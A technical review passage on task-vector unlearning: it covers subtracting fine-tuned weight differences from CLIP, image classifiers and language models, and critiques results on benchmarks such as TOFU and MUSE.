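# Task-Vector Unlearning Beyond Image Classifiers: What Carries Over to Large Language and Vision-Language Models

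## What task-vector unlearning is, and the case for extending it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times's lawsuit over the use of its articles in training. Removing data from a neural network is harder than deleting a record from a database, because training spreads the effect of each example across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can look up which weights encode a given person's address.

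Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would be a clean solution, but it is too expensive to do on request for a large model. Researchers therefore look for less expensive edits that come close to the same result. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as finding the $p_u$ that minimises some measure of distance $D(p_u, p^*)$, where $p_u$ is the output distribution of the edited model and $p^*$ is that of a model trained on everything except the unwanted data.

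The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, the retain set is the data whose influence should stay, and the retrained model is the one trained without the forget set. The retrained model is a harder standard to match than it looks, because an edit can remove too much as well as too little. For example, a network that never saw one particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat in it, because it has seen other cats. If an edited network fails on that photograph, it has lost more than it learned from that photograph.

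An obvious way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights so that the model's error on the forget set rises. Ren and colleagues describe this as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to degrade the rest of the model. Task-vector unlearning instead trains a copy of the model to be better at the unwanted task, records how the weights changed, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

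### Subtracting a task vector

The method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Start with a model whose weights are $\theta_0$. Fine-tune a copy on the forget set, that is, continue its training on that data alone, and call the new weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The task vector is the element-by-element difference:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$$

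Adding $\tau$ to $\theta_0$ reproduces the fine-tuned copy. Negation subtracts it instead:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau$$

The scaling coefficient $\lambda$ sets how far to go. A model with only three weights is enough to show the whole procedure:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| After fine-tuning on the forget set, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
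| Task vector, $\tau$ | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Subtraction with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Subtraction with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.35 | −0.20 | 1.05 |

Subtraction moves each weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so the first weight falls, the third rises, and the second, which fine-tuning did not change, stays where it was. In weight space, the edited model lies on the straight line through the original and the fine-tuned copy, on the opposite side of the original from the copy. The method reaches that point by extrapolation, without training a model there.

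Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ using a control task, which is unrelated to the forget set and used to check the rest of the model. For image models, they try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keep the largest one at which the model retains at least 95% of its original accuracy on the control task. The arithmetic takes little compute, and the edited model runs no slower than before. It requires the two sets of weights to match position by position, so a task vector from one architecture cannot be applied to another.

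In that procedure the model that supplies the starting point is also the model under repair. Work on language models usually separates the two. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, begin with a base model $\theta_0$ that has seen neither the forget set nor the retain set, and a full model $\theta_{\text{full}}$ that has learned both. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on the forget set alone, and subtract the resulting vector from the full model:

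$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

If the full version of the three-weight model were (0.70, 0.10, 0.95), subtraction with $\lambda = 1$ would give (0.40, 0.10, 1.05). Whatever the retain set did to the second weight survives intact. (Other choices of starting weights are possible, and the choice matters.)

### Four kinds of model

A standard image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns pixels into a list of numbers, and a final layer, which turns those numbers into one score per label. Its designers fix the labels before training, so a network for CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs, can only answer with one of ten labels. Networks of this size take little compute to retrain, so it is practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024), a refinement of task-vector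 unlearning, makes that comparison after removing a random tenth of the training images.

CLIP replaces the fixed labels with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in a shared space. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls the vectors of the $N$ true pairs together and pushes those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a dog"), and CLIP picks the description whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP can rank the texts it is given but cannot generate text. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune CLIP to get a task vector, they freeze the class vectors that the text encoder produced, so the edit changes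 only the image encoder.

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For a sequence $s$ of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, Cai and colleagues write its probability under weights $\theta$ as

$$p(s;\theta) = \prod_{i} p(t_i \mid t_{<i};\theta)$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Training raises this probability for the sequences in the training data. There is no list of labels here, and so no single score that belongs to a given fact. The same fact can surface in a hundred phrasings, or as an unstated step in an answer about something else. The weights that produce it also have to produce grammar, arithmetic and code.

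A generative vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that a user can ask about a picture and get an answer in words. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual design, in which the encoder turns the image into features, a small network called a projector maps those features into the language model's input format, and the language model generates text from the image and question. The parts can differ enormously in size. In a deliberately extreme case, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects an encoder of 400 million weights to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of 50 million, which leaves about 0.06% of the weights on the visual side. Knowledge can sit in more than one part of such a system. For the system to name the person in a photograph, the encoder has to distinguish the face,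 and the language model most likely has to supply the name. Anyone subtracting a task vector must therefore decide which part to subtract it from, a question that did not arise with CLIP.

CLIP is already a vision-language model. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the standard example of the contrastive family, which learns by matching pairs, and puts models built around a pre-trained language model in a different family. Kim and colleagues also call CLIP a vision-language model, but in an appendix they list "vision-language models" among the kinds of model to which their method should extend. Read literally, that would be an extension to something they had already tested. Their experiments don't test models that generate text, with or without image input.

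### The argument for extension

Kim and colleagues give two reasons to expect success. Their method looks for changes that recur across several fine-tuned copies of a model, and nothing in that idea is specific to pictures. Language models and vision-language models also tend to use the transformer, the same network design as the CLIP image encoders on which the method did well. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) adds some support from another direction. It reports that task arithmetic also works on the text models GPT-2 and T5, and that it fails on image transformers with random starting weights, which suggests that pre-training, and not anything peculiar to CLIP, makes it possible. (The random-weights experiment concerned adding task vectors to teach several tasks at once, so it bears on subtraction only indirectly.)

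This is a reasonable motive for trying, but a weak ground for confidence. A shared architecture guarantees that the subtraction is possible to compute. Whether it removes the right thing, and only that, depends on further assumptions which the appeal to transformers leaves unstated. There are five, and the evidence on each follows in later sections:

1. Fine-tuning on the forget set isolates the right direction in weight space.
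2. The thing to be removed is one that a single direction can capture.
3. Few weights carry it.
4. Those weights are not needed for other things.
5. Retention on a control task shows retention in general.

Consider what a perfect subtraction from the full model would have to achieve. If $\theta_{\text{r}}$ stands for the retrained model, then $\theta_{\text{full}} - \lambda\tau$ equals $\theta_{\text{r}}$ only when

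$$\lambda\tau = \theta_{\text{full}} - \theta_{\text{r}}$$

The right-hand side is the difference the forget set made when the model was trained on it together with the retain set, while the task vector measures the difference it makes alone. The two would be equal if the effects of separate data simply added up, but *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) states that joint fine-tuning is not additive. Each training step depends on where earlier steps left the weights, so the retain set changes what the model learns from the forget set. *Unmerge* also observes that most earlier work on subtraction assumes a forget vector is already available. It instead estimates the forget component from the full model's own weight changes. The assumption is even stranger for CLIP, because there is no version of CLIP from before it learned about cars. The fine-tuned copy therefore learns more about cars,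 and the method assumes that reversing this change removes what CLIP already knew. The weights need not match exactly, since different weights can give nearly the same behaviour, but moving them in the chosen direction must at least have the right effects.

Task-vector unlearning also needs a forget set whose examples have something coherent in common. Tang and colleagues restrict their method to requests to forget a concept (a class, a semantic group or a behaviour), of which the forget set is only a sample. They treat deleting arbitrary individual records as a separate problem. This distinction matters for language models. Insulting comments resemble one another, and fine-tuning on them plausibly shifts a model in one consistent way. The home addresses of two hundred unrelated people have little in common beyond being addresses. A vector from fine-tuning on them may mostly encode the format,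 in which case subtracting it would make the model worse at addresses in general without singling out those two hundred.

The idea that few weights carry the target comes from how *NegMerge* builds its vector. Kim and colleagues fine-tune many copies of the model on the same forget set under different training settings. They conjecture that an element whose sign agrees across all the resulting vectors reflects the forget set, while one whose sign varies reflects the settings. They average the elements that agree and set the rest to zero, a rule known as sign consensus. If a second copy of the three-weight model gave the task vector (0.20, 0.00, 0.10), only the first element would agree in sign with the earlier (0.30, 0.00, −0.10). The merged vector would be (0.25, 0.00, 0.00), and subtracting it would change one weight in three. The share of zeros, here two thirds, is the vector's sparsity.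 Subtraction could succeed even if many weights carried the target, because a vector that changes every weight might still do no harm, but a small edit seems less likely to affect something else.

That leaves the question of what else the edited weights do. The literature has a formal version of the hope that they do nothing else, under the name of weight disentanglement. In the definition that *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses, applied to the subtraction of a single vector, the model's output $f$ must satisfy

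$$f(x;\,\theta_0 - \lambda\tau) = f(x;\,\theta_0)$$

for every input $x$ outside the forget task. This is a condition on outputs, and it allows weights to have several uses as long as the effects of the edit cancel out elsewhere. Cai and colleagues doubt that language models come near it: what a model has learned about one entity may be so bound up with other knowledge that the task vector also contains changes the rest of the model depends on. A first-order approximation makes the worry concrete. Let $L_{\text{r}}$ be the model's error on the retain set. A small subtraction from weights $\theta$ changes that error by about $-\lambda\,\tau \cdot \nabla L_{\text{r}}(\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{r}}$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The change is positive, meaning damage, whenever a small step along $\tau$ would have *reduced* the error on the retain set.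 So the more the forget set and the retain set have to teach in common, the more subtraction should hurt.

Such damage would also be harder to detect in a language model than in CLIP. CLIP's control task is ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday images. Since CLIP only classifies in these experiments, accuracy on ImageNet's thousand varied categories is a fair proxy for the rest of what it does. No control task represents a language model's abilities as well. A model may stay fluent on encyclopedia text while losing some ability to write code or follow instructions, and a control task made of encyclopedia text would not detect the loss. The way researchers choose $\lambda$ adds a further difficulty. In the CLIP experiments, they subtract as much as they can while keeping control accuracy acceptable, so a good control score is partly a result of the selection. The score shows that the chosen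 $\lambda$ preserves performance on that one task, but it is evidence about unmeasured abilities only to the extent that they rise and fall with that performance.

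## What subtraction achieved in image models

Unlearning in image models covers two problems. One is to make CLIP perform poorly on a whole dataset, such as traffic signs, so low accuracy counts as success. The other is to make an ordinary classifier behave as if it had never trained on certain photographs. Success then means matching a model retrained without those photographs, which may still classify them correctly. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally worked on the two problems separately. Subtraction became known for its results on the CLIP problem. Its results on the classifier problem are good for easy data and poor for hard data.

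### Forgetting a dataset in CLIP

Ilharco and colleagues chose eight datasets for CLIP to forget: Cars (makes and models), DTD (textures), EuroSAT and RESISC45 (satellite and aerial images), GTSRB (German traffic signs), MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and SUN397 (scenes). For each one, they fine-tuned a copy of CLIP for 2,000 steps, with 128 images per step, subtracted the task vector from the original model, and measured accuracy on that dataset and on ImageNet, the control task. They did this for three versions of CLIP's image encoder: ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, "base" models that cut an image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14, a larger model with 14-pixel patches.

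The experiments compared subtraction with two alternatives, gradient ascent and a random vector. Gradient ascent used the same training settings as the fine-tuning. The random vector was scaled to change each layer by as much as the task vector did. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the eight datasets.

| | Original CLIP | Subtraction | Random vector | Gradient ascent | Fine-tuned on the target |
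|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, target | 48.3 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 2.7 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/32, control | 63.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B/16, target | 55.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 | 1.9 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B/16, control | 68.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 0.7 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L/14, target | 64.8 | 19.0 | 60.9 | 3.9 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L/14, control | 75.5 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 16.3 | 72.6 |

On ViT-L/14, subtraction lowered target accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0% and control accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. The random vector lowered control accuracy just as much, but target accuracy by only 3.9 points. The forgetting therefore comes from the direction of the edit. In plots over the whole range of λ, a task vector at first lowers target accuracy much faster than control accuracy as λ grows, while a random vector lowers both at about the same rate.

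There is also some evidence that the direction is reproducible. Mozafari (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, uses subtraction to undo two kinds of damage from bad training data: wrong labels, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a chosen answer. The method needs neither clean data nor the forget set, and it nearly eliminates the backdoors with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. It relies on proxy task vectors that stand in for the real corruption. According to *Subtract the Corruption*, the proxy vectors for label noise pointed in much the same direction whichever random draw of noise produced them. In CLIP and in DINOv3, another pre-trained image model, random vectors were almost at right angles to all the others. (The right angles are unsurprising, because a random direction among millions of weights is nearly perpendicular to almost anything. The agreement between the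 proxy vectors is more informative.)

Results on individual datasets varied widely around the averages. On ViT-L/14, subtraction cut accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST and from 58.6% to 6.7% on SVHN, but only from 77.8% to 32.0% on Cars and from 68.3% to 50.8% on SUN397. Overlap with the control task, ImageNet, explains little of this difference. ImageNet contains minivans and jeeps, so an edit that damages car recognition could also lower the control score, which would limit how far the subtraction can go. But when Ilharco and colleagues removed wheeled vehicles from ImageNet for the Cars target, and structures and geological formations for SUN397, accuracy after subtraction stayed at 32.0% on Cars and fell only to 48.1% on SUN397.

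The model's gain from fine-tuning is a better predictor. Across the datasets, the more accuracy rose when CLIP trained on the target, the more it fell under subtraction. ViT-L/14 gained least on Cars and SUN397, about 15 and 14 points. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when the gain is small, the task vector gives a less clear direction of improvement, so its reverse gives a less clear direction of decline. Two further tests fit this account. Subtraction removed much of CLIP's ability to read text in images, especially in the larger models. It was less effective at removing the recognition of celebrities, where fine-tuning on close to a million pictures of about a thousand people had brought only small gains. This limits the method, because fine-tuning can add little to what a model already does very well, and those abilities may well be the ones somebody wants removed.

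### What the 95% rule settles in advance

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ to keep at least 95% of the original control accuracy, so the control accuracies after subtraction largely reflect that rule. For ViT-L/14, the minimum was 71.7 (95% of 75.5), and the edited model scored 72.9. For ViT-B/32, the minimum was 60.2, and the edited model scored 60.9. The only independent result is how much the model forgets at the chosen λ. If subtraction were useless, the same rule would have led to a tiny λ, which would have preserved control accuracy but caused hardly any forgetting.

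The rule is a sensible way to compare methods because it holds one side of the trade-off nearly fixed. Later work on CLIP has kept it, which is why almost every ViT-B/32 result below has a control accuracy of about 60%. But the 95% threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would have led to less forgetting. Losing one correct answer in twenty might also be unacceptable in a deployed product.

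The rule also makes the main comparison uneven, because the task vector and the random vector each had a λ that could be reduced until the model kept enough control accuracy, while gradient ascent had no such setting. Its control accuracy of 0.3% on ViT-B/32 was measured after the full 2,000 steps, with no scaling back. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues add a way to scale it back by interpolating between the original weights and the weights after gradient ascent. Models partway between the two keep far more control accuracy and achieve better trade-offs than subtraction. They recommend this variant for cases where the model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly.

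The image results establish that forgetting directions exist in CLIP and that negating the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning finds a fairly good one, though not that subtraction is the best way to find one. For extensions of the method, the interpolated version of gradient ascent is the right baseline, because the collapsed version is much too easy to beat.

### Subtracting in the tangent space

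Subtraction assumes that if moving along τ makes the model better at a task, moving the same distance the other way makes it worse. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because the output is not a linear function of the weights. For example, a toy network might have one weight $w$ and output $w^2$, where a higher output means better performance. Fine-tuning moves the weight from 1 to 1.5, and the output rises from 1 to 2.25, a gain of 1.25. Subtraction moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, and the output falls to 0.25, a loss of only 0.75. In a network with millions of weights, the asymmetry could be much larger, and it could also affect inputs unrelated to the task.

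*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* removes the asymmetry by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ records how the output for input $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. It stays fixed at its value for the original model, so the output now depends on the weights in a straight line. In the toy example the approximation is $1 + 2(w-1)$, which gives 2 at $w = 1.5$ and 0 at $w = 0.5$, a gain and a loss of exactly 1. In general, subtracting a task vector gives

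$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0-\lambda\tau) = f(x;\theta_0) - \lambda\,\tau\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

which is the mirror image of adding it. (For CLIP this holds for the raw output of the image encoder. The model then rescales that output to a fixed length before comparing it with the text vectors.) The procedure is to fine-tune the linear model itself on the target dataset, take the difference in weights as before, and subtract it within the linear model.

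Subtraction lowered target accuracy much further with the linear network than with the ordinary one. On ViT-B/32, average target accuracy after subtraction was 24.0% with the ordinary network and 10.9% with the linear one, at control accuracies of 60.7% and 60.8%. The corresponding target accuracies were 19.2% and 11.3% on ViT-B/16, and 18.0% and 7.9% on ViT-L/14. The eight datasets, the control task and the 95% limit were the same as before.

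In an intermediate experiment, the vectors came from ordinary fine-tuning and only the subtraction took place in the linear model. Target accuracy on ViT-B/32 was 14.8%, so about 9 points of the 13-point gain came from linearising the network and the other 4 from also training the vector in the linear model. On ViT-B/16, the intermediate version did slightly better than training the vector in the linear model, at 10.8%. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* attributes the benefit to better weight disentanglement. It measured how often a model's predictions on one dataset changed when a second dataset's vector was also applied, and these changes stayed rare over a wider range of λ in linear models.

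The edited model, however, is no longer the original network. Every prediction requires computing the derivative of each operation as well as its value, so running the model usually takes two to three times as long, and training it takes about twice the memory. Plain subtraction adds no computation when the model runs. Kim and colleagues, who repeated the tangent-space experiments, left out ViT-L/14 for lack of computing resources, and that model is much smaller than current language models. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested subtraction only on CLIP. For T5, a text model, it measured only disentanglement.

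Some of the accuracies are also below chance. MNIST, SVHN and EuroSAT have ten classes each, so guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment, tangent-space subtraction on ViT-B/32 left accuracy at 0.1% on MNIST, 0.1% on EuroSAT and 0.7% on SVHN. Guessing would not produce an accuracy as low as 0.1% on MNIST, so the model's answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture, in a way that steers them away from the correct one. Ordinary subtraction on ViT-L/14 had a milder version of the same effect, leaving 2.7% on MNIST. Judged against a retrained model, this is over-forgetting, but the benchmark rewards it because lower accuracy always counts as better. Part of the tangent-space method's advantage may therefore come from over-forgetting rather than more complete removal. Over-forgetting doesn't explain all of the advantage, because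 on Cars, which has 196 classes, the linear model reached 13.5% where Kim and colleagues got 29.0% from the ordinary one, and both are far above chance.

### Merging many fine-tuned copies

Every task vector depends on choices unrelated to the forget set, such as the learning rate and how strongly the training images are distorted to add variety. Kim and colleagues found that on ViT-B/32 these choices could change accuracy on the forget set by up to 15 percentage points. Better forgetting tended to come with worse performance on the retain set. Choosing the best of many vectors does not avoid this trade-off, and it discards the rest.

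NegMerge uses all of them:

1. Fine-tune between 10 and 30 copies of the model on the forget set, each under different settings. In the main CLIP experiment there were 30, from three numbers of image distortions and ten strengths.
2. Average the resulting task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ under sign consensus, $\tau_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tau_k \odot m$. Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and the mask $m$ is 1 where all $n$ signs agree and 0 elsewhere.
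3. Subtract $\lambda\tau_{\text{merged}}$ from the original model, with λ chosen by the 95% rule for CLIP.

The mask sets an element to zero if even one of the 30 copies disagrees, and only 5–10% of the weights change. Merging 30 vectors took 37 seconds. The mask can be updated as each copy finishes training, so the copies don't all need to be stored.

The improvement on CLIP was consistent but modest. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the eight forget sets, where lower is better. Control accuracy was nearly equal within each column.

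| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single task vector | 23.63 | 20.64 | 19.17 |
| Plain average of all vectors | 22.50 | 21.51 | 18.10 |
| NegMerge | 20.76 | 19.24 | 17.32 |
| Best single vector, tangent space | 8.88 | 6.92 | not run |
| NegMerge, tangent space | 8.03 | 6.60 | not run |

Merging gained between 1.4 and 2.9 points with the ordinary network and less than one point in the tangent space. Linearising the network gained more than 13 points. The benefit of merging also depends on the pool of fine-tuned copies. Kim and colleagues tried seven pools on ViT-B/32, and NegMerge beat the best single vector in all of them, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. The pool used for the main result gave the largest margin.

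The NegMerge paper also argues that merging requires no extra computation. Someone searching for the best single vector has to fine-tune all 30 copies anyway, then test about 20 values of λ on each, for a total of 600 evaluations against NegMerge's 20. That is true if a search is necessary, but a good recipe for CLIP already existed. Ilharco and colleagues had used one fixed recipe per model and reported 24.0% on ViT-B/32 and 19.0% on ViT-L/14, while the best of 30 copies reached 23.63% and 19.17%. Since the search made little difference, the fair comparison for CLIP is between 30 rounds of fine-tuning and one. The case for merging is stronger for a new kind of model, where nobody knows the right settings and a bad guess could make the result 15 points worse.

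The conjecture behind the mask, that constant signs reflect the forget set and varying signs reflect the training settings, is less certain than the results. To test it, Kim and colleagues subtracted only the elements with conflicting signs and compared the outcome with the normal mask. On Cars, subtracting the agreeing elements lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 27.4%, while subtracting the conflicting ones lowered it to 40.2%. The agreeing elements clearly worked better, but if the conflicting ones were only noise from the training settings, subtracting them should have worked about as badly as subtracting a random vector, which left Cars at 54.1% in the earlier experiments. The gap was smaller on GTSRB, where accuracy fell from 32.5% to 6.2% with the agreeing elements and 9.1% with the conflicting ones. The mask evidently discards much of what the model needs to recognise traffic signs, which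 is perhaps to be expected when an element counts as conflicting even if 29 of its 30 signs agree.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, address the same sensitivity differently. They observe that unlearning works less well when predictions vary more between task vectors. Averaging the predictions of many edited models would reduce that variation, but training and running so many models takes a lot of compute. They instead use a small number $Q$ of task vectors as the corners of a simplex, the shape that generalises a triangle. Every point inside it is a weighted average of the corners and represents a task vector that other fine-tuning settings might have produced. They then derive a formula for the average output of infinitely many models drawn uniformly from the simplex, which removes the need to sample them. NegMerge averages weights to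 produce one ordinary network, while this method averages the networks' outputs. Dong and colleagues report better unlearning across a range of datasets. Both methods treat a single task vector as one noisy sample of the desired direction, as does much of the recent work on CLIP-style models. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), however, address a different problem in *CATA*, removal requests that arrive one after another.

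### Forgetting training examples in a classifier

In the second problem, the aim is to match a retrained model rather than to drive accuracy down. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget a random tenth of its training images. They fine-tuned copies of the classifier on those images and subtracted the resulting change in weights. They measured accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and unseen test images, along with a privacy score. The privacy score is based on membership inference, an attack meant to detect whether a given example was in the training data. A higher score means that the model reveals less about the forgotten images. The average gap is the mean distance from the retrained model across these four measurements.

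| | Retain set | Forget set | Test set | Privacy score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.00 | 94.76 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Best single task vector | 98.36 | 94.85 | 91.49 | 10.91 | 1.62 |
| NegMerge | 99.15 | 96.63 | 92.71 | 12.87 | 1.07 |
| SalUn, all data | 99.62 | 97.15 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
| SalUn, forget set only | 99.88 | 99.89 | 94.42 | 9.51 | 2.20 |

SalUn, a rival method, concentrates its changes on the weights most sensitive to the forget set. Without using the retain set, NegMerge came slightly closer to retraining than SalUn did with all the data, and much closer than SalUn did with only the forget set.

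The retrained model still classifies 94.76% of the forgotten images correctly, however, so there is little to remove. Another method in the comparison, which trains the network on random labels for the forget set, still classified 99.98% of that set correctly, yet its average gap was only 4.19. The useful range is therefore about 0 to 4. Within that range, NegMerge's improvement from 1.62 to 1.07 is worth having, but it does not come from better forgetting. On the forget set, the single vector is 0.09 points from the retrained model, while NegMerge is 1.87 points away. NegMerge has the smaller average gap because it preserves more accuracy on the retain and test sets and matches the privacy score.

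Other networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With Swin-T, a transformer, the gap was 0.78 for NegMerge and 0.99 for a single vector. With VGG-16, an older convolutional design, the gaps were 1.50 and 1.64, respectively. When the unlearning request grew to half of the training images, the gaps rose to 5.20 and 5.50.

Both methods did worse on harder data. On CUB, a collection of photographs of bird species, the average gap was 7.30 for NegMerge and 7.41 for a single vector. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 17.46 and 17.54. The error on the Tiny ImageNet retain set was larger than this average. After NegMerge, the model scored 75.95% on the images it was supposed to keep, almost a quarter below the retrained model's 99.98%. It was still too accurate on the images it was supposed to forget, scoring 71.87% against the retrained model's 63.60%.

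The likely reason is that a random tenth of the images has the same classes as the other nine tenths. What the network learns from one group mostly helps with the other, so subtracting it hurts accuracy on both. Only the memory of particular pictures is unique to the forget set, and there is no obvious way to separate it from general skill at the classes in the task vector. CIFAR-10 may hide the problem because its classes are few and easy, so the network can lose some skill and still classify well. A person who asks for their own photographs to be erased from a training set wants the model to forget particular images, and CLIP's success with traffic signs is weak evidence that subtraction can do this.

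A coherent target helps with forgetting, but the edit still lowers test accuracy. When Kim and colleagues removed an entire class from the CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on that class fell to 0.1% with a single vector and 0.8% with NegMerge, compared with 0% for the retrained model. Test accuracy fell to 80.6% and 81.8%, compared with 92.5% for the retrained model. Both shortfalls are more than twice what a 95% limit would have allowed.

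## The first tests on language models and the choice of starting weights

Retraining a large language model for every unlearning test would be too expensive, so two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, fine-tune an existing model on new material and test how well a method removes part of it. The retrained model can then be produced by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set. This design also guarantees a base model that has never seen the data, which is often unavailable for real removal requests.

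### What TOFU and MUSE measure

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about 200 invented authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model cannot have learned anything about them before fine-tuning. The standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (2, 10 or 20 authors) and keep the rest.

Cai and colleagues define the main scores, including extraction strength, which measures how easily a model reproduces an answer word for word. It equals $1 - k/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete it, the score is 0.75. After successful unlearning, the score should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

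Forget quality compares the edited model with the retrained one. For each question in the forget set, the evaluators take the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers and divide it by the probability of the right answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models. Its p-value is close to 1 when the distributions look alike and close to 0 when they clearly differ. Cai and colleagues report the logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0 and worse scores are negative. A model can score badly by remembering or forgetting too much.

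The p-value also depends on the number of questions, because a larger sample makes a given difference easier to detect. Before any unlearning, the same 1-billion-weight Llama model scores −2.2 on the 1% task and −11.8 on the 5% task. Forget quality is therefore useful for ranking methods on one task, but not for comparing tasks of different sizes.

Model utility measures how well unlearning preserves the knowledge that should remain. Its three metrics are the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, and the ratio of wrong to right answers. The evaluators calculate each metric on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, so it falls sharply if any one of them is close to zero.

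*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. Its news task uses BBC articles published after August 2023, with about 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. In its books task, the forget set is the Harry Potter series, about 1.1 million tokens, and the retain set is fan-wiki articles about the series. Both models have 7 billion weights. Lee and colleagues chose Llama-2 for the news task because Meta released it before the articles existed, and ICLM for the books task because its pre-training data does not include the novels.

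Verbatim recall is the MUSE score for copying. The evaluators give the model the opening of a passage and measure how much its continuation overlaps with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. Knowledge recall applies the same measure to short answers to questions about the text. On the retain set, knowledge recall serves as the measure of utility. (MUSE also includes a membership test for privacy, and it tests how some methods cope with larger forget sets and repeated requests.)

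### Almost no forgetting on MUSE

Lee and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, including task-vector subtraction. To get the vector, they fine-tuned the full model on the forget set for another ten epochs (passes through the data) so that it overfitted. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the full model's weights.

| | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge recall, forget set | Knowledge recall, retain set |
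|---|---|---|---|
| News, full model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, after subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| News, retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Books, full model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, after subtraction | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Books, retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

The edited models could still recite the text. On the news task, the 95% interval for verbatim recall was 54.1 to 62.9 before subtraction and 52.6 to 62.0 after it, so the difference of 1.2 points is well within the uncertainty. The largest change was in knowledge of the books, which fell by 7 points, but the intervals still overlap, and the retrained model scored another 23 points lower.

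The text of the paper's July 2024 version does not match this table. In the introduction, Lee and colleagues write that task vectors are "especially effective" at removing both kinds of memorisation but sharply reduce utility. In the results section, they write that every method reduced utility by at least 24%. In the table, however, subtraction left verbatim recall intact and slightly raised the retain score on news. The table is more reliable because it includes confidence intervals and because a later experiment also found no useful forgetting.

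*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reran the task-vector baseline, following the original implementation. Verbatim recall of the books fell from 99.7 to 98.9. On news, it rose from 56.3 to 66.7, while knowledge recall on the retain set fell from 54.6 to 50.3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method "fails completely" because the model remains nearly identical to the original. That fits the books result, but the ten-point rise on news is larger than the margin of error in the original table, so the subtraction evidently did change the news model, increasing the recall it was meant to reduce. The experiment copied the original settings, so it confirms that they fail but doesn't show whether others would.

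### Two ways to build the vector

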